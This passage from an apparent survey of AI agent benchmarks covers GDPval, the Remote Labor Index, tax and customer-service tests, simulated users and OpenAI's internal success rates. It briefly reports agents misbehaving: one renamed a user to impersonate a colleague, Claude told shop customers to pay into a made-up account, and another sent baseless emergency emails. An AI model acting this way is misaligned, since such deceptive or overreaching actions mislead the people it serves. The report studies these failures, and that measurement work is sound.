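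Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from raters, but found it was often still obvious when a model had written it. Raters who expect weak arguments from models might mark those critiques down. A model under test could also score well by recognising the style of a critique without following its argument, because the model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong.

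An expert takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short text, and longer for longer texts. At that rate, the 2,140 ratings in the 2026 dataset would have taken about 180 to 535 hours. To check how well the raters agreed, four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them.

Larger pieces of work take longer to judge, which keeps samples small. If three experts each spent two hours on every AI-designed evaluation, judging 50 designs would take 300 hours of their time, and they would have to start again with the next model. If they judged only ten designs and found none useful, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they found none useful out of 50, it could be as high as 6%. Benchmarks in which professionals grade reports or legal documents have the same problem.

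AI graders would make such work much cheaper to mark. Cooper and colleagues gave a model their marking guide and some rated arguments against a position, then asked it to mark a new argument written by another model. They describe the marks as fairly accurate. The method still depends on human experts, though, who had already rated several arguments against each position.

The third test in the index avoids expert marks by checking whether a model contradicts itself. For example, a model that gives claim A a probability of 40% shouldn't give "A and B" a probability of 50%. The researchers generated nearly 14,000 such checks with software and use only the 567 they approved by hand. A model that fails many of them can't be trusted on the subject. Passing proves much less, since a model that answered 50% to every question would never fail the "A and B" check.

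## Professional work graded by experts

Experts can grade work that no program can check, and since 2025 evaluators have paid them to grade ordinary professional jobs as well as the judgment tasks in AI research. An agent does a job typical of a lawyer, nurse or architect, and people judge the result against a professional's. Two teams published benchmarks of this kind in October 2025. On one, the best model equalled or beat a professional on nearly half of the tasks, while on the other, the best agent did acceptable work on one project in forty.

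### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, covers 44 US occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. The team took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, chose the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work.

Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product a professional made in response. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client. The agent gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and returns a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

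OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for its headline scores. An expert in the occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, and ranked the products. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts could sometimes guess which product came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's output occasionally contained the name Grok.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its products rated as good as the professional's or better. GPT-5 reached about 39% and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026, at 74%, winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. Parity on this measure is above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. With 14% ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would win 43% and score 57%. Opus 4.1 was therefore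 somewhat short of parity in 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro was well past it.

A product can lose to a professional's and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing products. About 29% were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% rated catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases the new rater preferred the model's product. The remaining 48% or so were acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If these shares hold for all of GPT-5's losses, about 82% of its products were usable (39% + 0.71 × 61%), twice the 39% that matched a professional's. This estimate is rough, partly because the second round of raters saw only losses and could not catch faults in products that had won.

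The team also estimated how much time such a model would save a professional who does the whole job by hand if the model fails. On the 220 tasks, the work took an average of 404 minutes by hand and checking took 109 minutes, while GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes. At a success rate of 39%, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast. A model has to succeed on more than about 27% of tasks (109/404) to make up for the checking time, and GPT-4o falls short of that, so using it would slow the professional down. At a success rate of 74%, with the same checking time, the professional would work about 1.85 times as fast. The estimate leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the professional misses.

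GDPval's tasks are much cleaner than the work in most jobs. The instructions contain the full context, and the team left out work that involves extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. The graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified by the standards of their occupations. When the team shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find particular data in the files, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

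### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index*. Most were past jobs that freelancers on the platform Upwork agreed to sell. One client wanted a 3D model and five product animations for a set of earbuds, which the freelancer reported took 60 hours. Another wanted "Singing in the Rain" arranged for a particular list of instruments. The projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

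The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its product with the freelancer's. The agent passes a project if most of them decide that its product satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects the agent passes.

The best agent in 2025, a commercial product named Manus, passed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 2.1% and GPT-5 1.7%. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 out of $143,991. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

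Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's experts, but agreement is easy when nearly every product fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of products would agree 95% of the time. The evaluators also spent an average of only 11 minutes on each product. That is probably enough to reject a truncated video, but it may be too little to catch a subtle fault in a good-looking product, and such products have become more common since then.

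| Date | Highest-scoring agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites it, along with figures of about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An agent that scores 41.3% passes about 99 of the 240 projects.

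Some of the increase is due to agents getting more time and better tools. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. For the July results, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. But these changes can't explain all of the increase. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first agents and still scored only 4%. In July, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 6.3%, 8.3% and 15.8% under much the same conditions, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

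The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. After being tuned on older models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while people gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. A judge has to inspect the 3D file in the right program to notice this, and AI judges are unreliable at operating such software for the same reasons that AI workers are.

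### Why the two results were so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Context | Everything necessary, in the instructions and files | Everything necessary, in the brief and files |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides, emails | 3D models, video, audio, designs, web pages |
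| Test | An expert rates the product as good as a professional's, or better | It meets the brief as well as a freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| Best score in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Context can't account for the difference, since both teams gave agents all the information they needed and neither allowed questions. The grading standard can't explain it either. A GDPval product loses if the expert prefers the professional's version, whereas a freelance product fails only if it is significantly worse. GPT-5's losing products suggest that a looser standard should raise scores a great deal, yet scores on the freelance index are far lower.

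The length of the Center for AI Safety's projects, which averaged 29 hours of human work, probably doesn't explain why agents did poorly on them. Models did best on GDPval tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, but the center found that success rates within its own projects were flat or rose slightly as human time increased. An agent may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled professional can transcribe quickly, yet finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The center therefore concluded that a time horizon doesn't fit this kind of work.

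The most likely cause is the kind of work each benchmark tests. The index includes only projects that evaluators could inspect in a web viewer, which excludes work such as back-end programming that suits agents well. The remaining projects are weighted heavily towards design, animation and 3D work. The few successes in 2025 were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for data visualisations. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which models do best.

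Agents also have trouble checking work that people look at or listen to. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to this, and GDPval provides supporting evidence. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made contained black squares. When a longer prompt told the model to convert its files into images and look at them before submitting, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

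Neither headline number therefore describes professional work in general. In late 2025, a reader could conclude from GDPval alone that models had nearly caught up with professionals, or from the index alone that agents were useless for paid work. Both benchmarks measured how well agents carry out a clear, complete request. Brand and Burnham expect that even agents with perfect scores on them would not automate these jobs from end to end, though people would spend more of their time delegating and checking.

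### When the client doesn't know what to ask

Professionals often get a pile of records and a question that misses the real problem. Some newer benchmarks include these difficulties. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, puts the relevant documents among duplicates and files from unrelated projects, and the best model scored 30% in February 2026. The tax edition of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (October 2026) goes further by including problems that the client has not noticed. Surge AI sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, so it gains if they believe their models lack skills its data could teach.

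The benchmark has 50 assignments across eight areas of tax practice. They come with 1,789 files in all, a median of 30 per assignment, including filed returns, payroll records, contracts and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. In one assignment, an industrial company believes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews' work lists jobs in five states, so it may owe taxes in the others.

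In another, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Under the usual US rule, a seller can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Suppose Anna had lived there continuously since 2020.

| Sale closes | Five-year period starts | Months she lived there in that period |
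|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | October 2021 | 34 |
| January 2027 | January 2022 | 31 |
| August 2027 | August 2022 | 24 |
| September 2027 | September 2022 | 23 |

Both of Anna's dates qualify, and an agent that tells her so has answered her question correctly. But every month of delay removes a month from the count, and after the end of August 2027 she no longer qualifies. House sales are often delayed or fall through. At a tax rate of 15%, losing the full exclusion would cost her $37,500. A tax adviser would be expected to warn her about the deadline, even though she didn't ask about one.

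OpenAI's Astra left the deadline out in all five of its attempts, while Anthropic's Opus included it in all five, which suggests a consistent difference between the models rather than luck. Opus also made mistakes. In an assignment about dividing retirement accounts, Opus 5.5 told a separating couple that they were not legally married, which Surge AI calls an unverified assumption, and based its advice on that.

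Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at every assignment, as in Anna's case, they passed 27, 24 and 23 of 250 attempts, so the ranking means little.

The rates are low partly because an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria in the assignment's marking guide. If a guide has 40 equally weighted criteria, an attempt can miss at most two. An agent that meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 22% of its attempts, and one that meets each 85% of the time would pass only 5%. A strict threshold is reasonable for a tax return, where one wrong figure can spoil the rest, but a pass rate near 10% doesn't mean that the agents got 90% of the work wrong. Marking for omissions also favours an agent that lists every conceivable tax issue over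 one that picks out the important deadline, unless the guide penalises clutter.

Partial credit gives a very different impression from a pass rate. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the marking guide (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees in a newer round either, which included both of those models. An agent that averages 65% would seldom pass a 95% threshold, so the same work could produce a headline of "two-thirds" or "hardly ever". Eleven tasks from one organisation are weak evidence about other workplaces, but the graders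 knew exactly what they would have accepted from a colleague.

### Which occupations the benchmarks cover

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared the content of 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. They used a language model to match a sample of tasks from each benchmark to job families and skills in O\*NET, a government database that breaks occupations down into tasks and activities. In a check of 90 tasks, the model's matches agreed with those of human annotators about 90% of the time.

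Most of the tasks fell under computer and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Some other fields also consist largely of work done on computers but hardly appear.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues say the imbalance exists mostly because benchmark designers prefer fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify.

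They also calculated each benchmark's coverage, the percentage of job families and skills that its tasks touch. GDPval had the highest coverage, at 47.8% of job families (11 of 23) and 58.5% of skills (24 of 41). SWE-bench, the collection of software issues that METR's maintainers reviewed in part, touches 3 families and 7 skills. The Remote Labor Index touches 5 families and 7 skills, but this count is based on only nine of its public projects and probably understates the full set's coverage.

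Coverage measures only breadth, because a single task is enough to count a job family as covered. GDPval's public set has five tasks for each occupation, so its win rate for lawyers, for example, depends on how typical those five are of legal work. Together, the 43 benchmarks touch 35 of the 41 skills, but they concentrate on two, getting information and working with computers. Few tasks involve dealing with other people, although most jobs require it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index exclude such work by design, and the main attempts to include it are simulated offices where agents can consult colleagues.

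## Work that involves other people and changing conditions

Benchmark designers usually test how agents deal with people by having a language model play the people. In one task from τ-bench, the best-known test of this kind, the model plays a customer named Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She doesn't know that the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Once she learns this, she wants whichever option saves her more money, and to hear both amounts. Returning the bottle saves her $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle.

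The arithmetic is easy, but the agent has to get the facts from the customer a piece at a time, notice that the shop's rules forbid what she asked for, explain the choice, and then act once. If it processes the exchange first, the shop will no longer take the bottle back. In office work, colleagues also know things that aren't in any file, and in work that runs for days, events happen while the agent is busy with something else. METR's tasks contain very little of this, so the evidence has to come from other benchmarks.

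### Customers and company rules

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The agent gets a policy document and tools that read and change a database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. The designers worded each instruction so that the policy allows only one correct outcome. The agent passes if the final database matches that outcome and the agent's messages contain whatever the customer needed to know. This check misses some faults, such as issuing a refund without first asking for the confirmation the policy requires.

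GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, passed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues read 36 of its failures in the shop. In over half, the agent acted on the wrong details or gave the customer wrong information, and in a quarter it took the wrong kind of action. One customer, for example, wanted to exchange "a couple of items". The exchange tool works only once per order, so the policy tells the agent to get the full list of items first, but the agent exchanged one item immediately and could not exchange the other. In most of the remaining cases, the agent did only part of the job. When a customer wanted a wrong address corrected in every order, for example, it stopped after checking one.

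Without the policy document, GPT-4o's score fell from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks and from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so the model hardly needed to read them, but it couldn't guess the airline's baggage allowance for each membership tier and cabin.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes telecom support tasks in which a customer has a faulty phone. Only the customer can restart it or turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to talk them through the repair. The same models were also tested with a written summary of the problem and direct control of the phone. Having to work through a customer lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. The fault and its fix were the same in both setups, which makes this an unusually clean measurement of the difficulty a person adds to a task. Agents also tended to do worse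 when the customer was a retired librarian bewildered by technical terms than when it was a patient office administrator.

Models have since come close to solving these three sets of tasks.

| Domain | Best early score | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 61% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 89% (Qwen3.5-397B, 2026) |
| Airline | 35% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87% (GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, 2026) |
| Telecom | about 50% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others, 2025) | 98.5% (Qwen3.5-397B, 2026) |

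The recent scores come from *J-tau* by Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), who tested 11 models on the English tasks while building a Japanese version. The early scores are not strictly comparable, because Sierra and outside contributors have corrected many tasks since then. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the shop and airline tasks were still invalid. In some, the instruction omits which of several payment cards the customer prefers, so a faultless agent passes only by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate was 95% on the airline tasks that needed no repair and 28% on the six that did, so about two-thirds of its failures were on those six.

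Yano and colleagues also found an error that inflates weak models' scores. The benchmark's software treated an empty reply from the agent as a technical fault and, if retries didn't help, left the run out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, scored 93% on the airline tasks under this rule, and 29% once they counted its empty replies as failures.

### Succeeding every time

A customer-service agent handles the same request many times, and an average success rate doesn't show how often it will get that request wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks.

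Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 80%. Its pass^4, the chance that four attempts at a task all succeed, is 100% for the first half and 0.6⁴, or 13%, for the second, which averages to about 56%. Another agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has the same average success rate, but its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

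Software benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task with a 60% success rate, pass@4 is 97%. This measure is useful when a programmer has good tests and can keep whichever attempt works, but it is less useful when an agent handles airline bookings, because a single failed attempt can cancel a passenger's flight by mistake.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

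pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With five successes in eight runs, pass^4 for that task is 5/70, or 7%. Raising 5/8 to the fourth power instead gives 15%, and this method overstates reliability on average.

GPT-4o passed 61% of shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of passing a task on all eight attempts, was below 25%. With a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others. METR later found the same pattern for GPT-5 on software tasks of similar length.

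### Rules scattered over 700 documents

The early τ-bench tasks give the agent one policy document and a list of tools. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, and a task requires about 19 of them on average. The documents also mention 51 tools that the agent can use only after finding them. One customer has lost a wallet and wants to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. Customers also change the situation, as in one scripted turn where the agent freezes three debit cards and the customer then reports finding one of them in a jacket pocket.

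When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best result was GPT-5.2's 25.5%, and no setup had a pass^4 above 13.4%. The best model passed just 40% of tasks even when it was given the necessary documents in advance, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. The top score reached 37.4% by May, according to the *news* page of Victor Barres, one of the researchers. In December it was 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max, on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page. The top score has therefore doubled in nine months, but failing almost half of the tasks would still be unacceptable at a bank.

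The older tasks become harder still when agents do them by voice. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which appeared in the same month, simulated callers had accents, background noise and bad connections, and they interrupted the agent. Voice agents passed 26–38% of tasks under these conditions and 31–51% with clean audio, while text models that reason before answering passed about 85%. Voice agents most often failed because they misheard a letter in a name or email address, so they couldn't confirm who the caller was and continue.

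### Colleagues who have to be asked

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu et al., 2024) simulates a small software company. The agent has a browser, a command line and the company's internal websites for code, files, project management and chat, and language models play the other employees. Each task has several checkpoints (*TheMCPCompany*, 2025), and an agent that finishes only part of the work gets partial credit.

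The best agent in the original tests completed 30% of the tasks. Some of the failures were social. In one run, the agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to question in the chat program, so it renamed another user to match. The models tested are now well out of date, and many of the tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to colleagues.

Newer models still consult people too little. In Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues' *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), an agent builds a customer-service agent for a business, using handbooks, emails, spreadsheets and recordings. In some of the 53 tasks, the designers remove certain requirements from the records and give them to a simulated client, who reveals them only when asked, so they can tell exactly which requirements the agent never asked about. The score is the share of simulated customers that the finished customer-service agent serves correctly. Claude Opus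 5, running in Claude Code, scored 23.9%, compared with 82.2% for a customer-service agent written by experts.

Agents told the client almost nothing and didn't interview them, so their products missed requirements that one question would have revealed. They also searched the records by keyword instead of reading them, and tested their products only against their own understanding of the business. Together, these habits caused the 58-point gap.

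### Agents as teammates

A customer or client wants the agent to succeed at the task, but a teammate may want something else, or may need help and not ask for it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 240 tasks drawn from sources such as aviation accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems and negotiations. The agent works in a team of two to five, in which one teammate follows a script that creates a particular problem and any others are small language models. Each agent also attempts every task alone with all the facts. Only tasks it can solve alone count towards its score, so a low score shows poor teamwork and not a lack of skill.

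The average scores below are for five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at their default settings.

| What the team needs from the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report a colleague's misconduct | 100 |
| Refuse an unsafe shortcut | 96 |
| Ask for the fact that a teammate hasn't thought to mention | 88 |
| Steer the team back to its deadline | 83 |
| Check and repair work inherited from a model that cheated | 81 |
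| Act on a need that is nobody's job | 73 |
| Win back a teammate who is upset and has gone quiet | 45 |
| Hold out for the best joint deal against a pushy teammate | 16 |

Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning had the best overall score, 82.2 out of 100. Tasks drawn from accident reports were the easiest, and those drawn from negotiations and team decisions were the hardest.

In one negotiation, two groups of campers divide food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the split with the highest combined value, 39 points. When the other group's leader threatened to walk away, Opus accepted a split worth 37. The leading models found the best deal in every run when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs, in 84% of runs with a reasonable teammate, and in 14% with a pushy one. They nearly always asked about the teammate's needs, so they gave in despite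 understanding the problem. Extra reasoning made them give in more often.

These figures make the failure look worse than it was. On average, the models' deals were still worth 95% of the best possible total. People did no better in the recorded negotiations behind 13 of the tasks, where only one pair reached the best deal, although they were bargaining for their own points. Still, an agent that reliably yields to threats would be a poor choice for negotiating with a supplier who knows that it does.

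When models fail to take the initiative, it is mostly because they don't notice that anything is needed. In one task, the agent places orders for a university purchasing team, and a supplier announces that prices will rise by 9% on Monday. A colleague on leave has an approved order for £18,640 waiting until Monday. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue and placed the order early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders. In another task, a patient with a latex allergy is on a colleague's surgery list. Opus caught the problem, but Astra never opened the list. In an earlier round of these tests, three leading models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet day but in only 72% when they had a full load of their own work, as is normal in an office.

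### Surroundings that change while the agent works

Unlike in most benchmarks, events in *Gaia2* (2026), from Meta, happen whether or not the agent acts. The agent uses simulated everyday apps such as email and shopping. A task might be to message two colleagues and book a taxi if neither has answered within three minutes. In some scenarios other agents run the apps, and the agent being tested has to coordinate with them, according to *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying platform. A program checks each action that changes something, such as sending a message or buying a product.

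GPT-5 had the best early result, 42%, but did badly on time-sensitive tasks. Long reasoning improves a model's answers on most benchmarks, but an agent that thinks for four minutes will miss a three-minute deadline. This problem doesn't appear in a test environment that stays fixed while the agent thinks.

Running a shop means working for a long time under changing conditions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent a simulated vending machine and $500. The agent emails suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score is the value of its cash and stock at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs. In Sonnet's shortest run, it couldn't stock the products it had ordered. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed "due to complete system failure", and then sent emergency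 emails about unauthorised charges when the daily fee continued. These actions all followed from one early misunderstanding. The breakdowns did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them.

*AutoVend* (2026) tests later agents on a harder version of the task, in which they manage a network of vending machines that share a warehouse and every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that follows fixed stock-control rules. This is a demanding comparison because fixed rules handle stock control well, but a shop owner would make the same comparison.

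### How well simulated people stand in for real ones

Nearly all of these scores depend on a language model or a script that plays a person, and these simulated people make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had annotators read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. It made an error in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones. Errors made success impossible in 12–13% of those conversations but in only 6% of the telecom ones, probably because the simulated phone limits what the customer can do and report.

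*UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated customers separately from the agents they test, but it measures only whether they follow their instructions. A simulated customer may do that perfectly and still be unlike a real one. Two other teams compared simulated customers with people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulators were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when the conversation went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. They also often rated the agent more favourably than people did.

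*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shop tasks. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on the hardest ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the bias. One possible explanation is that a real person can rescue a conversation that is going badly, while a simulated customer keeps to its instructions. The simulated customers were also the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English, so a company that tests with them could overlook an agent's problems with those speakers in particular.

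Designers can reduce the variation by scripting the person, as Wu and colleagues did. Their teammate speaks only fixed lines, which AI judges select by labelling the agent's last message. Every model therefore faces the same pressure, although real colleagues are less predictable. Simulators are still good for comparing many models quickly and cheaply, but a high score with one is weak evidence of how an agent will do with the public.

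In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. These customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the agent, so they were probably harder on it than ordinary shoppers would have been. In a later phase, newer models and stricter procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, mostly ended the losses, but staff could still talk the agent into bad ideas.

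## Success rates on tasks delegated inside AI companies

AI companies can observe agents doing real work on a far larger scale than one office shop allows, because their staff give agents tasks all day. These tasks weren't written as tests, so they contain much of the messiness that benchmarks leave out. The requests are as vague as colleagues' requests usually are, the code has a history, and the person who asked wants to use the result. But the records are harder to interpret than benchmark results because they lack a fixed set of tasks, timings of people doing the same work, and a single check applied to every run.

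OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, in two reports with the main title *Research acceleration*, released on 6 September and 18 November 2026. The September report covers the company's whole research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

### How OpenAI estimates success

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to label the outcome of each task. OpenAI kept only tasks with a clear outcome and sorted them by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several task lengths, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

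The November figures count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so the rates do not continue the September series. They are also hard to compare with that series because they count only unaided successes. If more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in March needed help, an unaided rate of 13% would mean that agents and people together succeeded more than 26% of the time.

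In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. The two statements are compatible, since the announced system can have human help and need not succeed every time, but someone who read only the announcement would probably expect a higher success rate.

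### Easy and hard kinds of work

Success rates varied widely by type of work. OpenAI put the unaided success rate between 1 August and 18 October at 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

Several things could explain the difference. A training run produces a steady stream of measurements, so an agent monitoring one gets plenty of feedback. Serving code has to be fast, fit into a large existing system and hold up under heavy use, and some of its faults appear only later. The two rates may also reflect different standards of success. If 70% of monitored runs have no fault, an agent that always reports no fault will be right 70% of the time but useless as a monitor. The 79% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the runs had problems and how many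 of those problems the agents caught.

OpenAI's researchers gave mixed opinions of the agents in interviews for the November report, summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

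The complaints about slop matter for the success rates because code can do what the researcher asked and still cause problems for everyone who works on it afterwards. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Unless OpenAI's classifier applies a reviewer's standards, it probably counts some code like this as successful.

The researchers still value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of the agents' value. But an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can be worth having if its failures are quick to spot and do little harm.

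### When staff change what they delegate

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents between March and October. Such a change can raise the success rate even if the agents stay the same.

Suppose a team delegates only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code. The October success rates below are OpenAI's, and the other numbers are invented.

| | March: share of tasks | March: success | October: share of tasks | October: success |
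|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 20% | 60% | 40% | 79% |
| Serving code | 80% | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| All tasks | 100% | 24% | 100% | 47% |

The overall rate roughly doubles, much as OpenAI's did. But if the team had kept its March mix of tasks, the October rate would have been 36% (0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25%). So about half of the rise in this example comes from better agents, and the rest from giving them more of the work they do well.

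The mix of tasks did change in a similar way at OpenAI. In January, researchers used agents mostly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, agents were doing more of every kind of work, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring, the task with the 79% success rate. OpenAI measured this in tokens (the units of text a model processes), which may not match the number of tasks. The mix also may not have changed in the same way within each band of task lengths.

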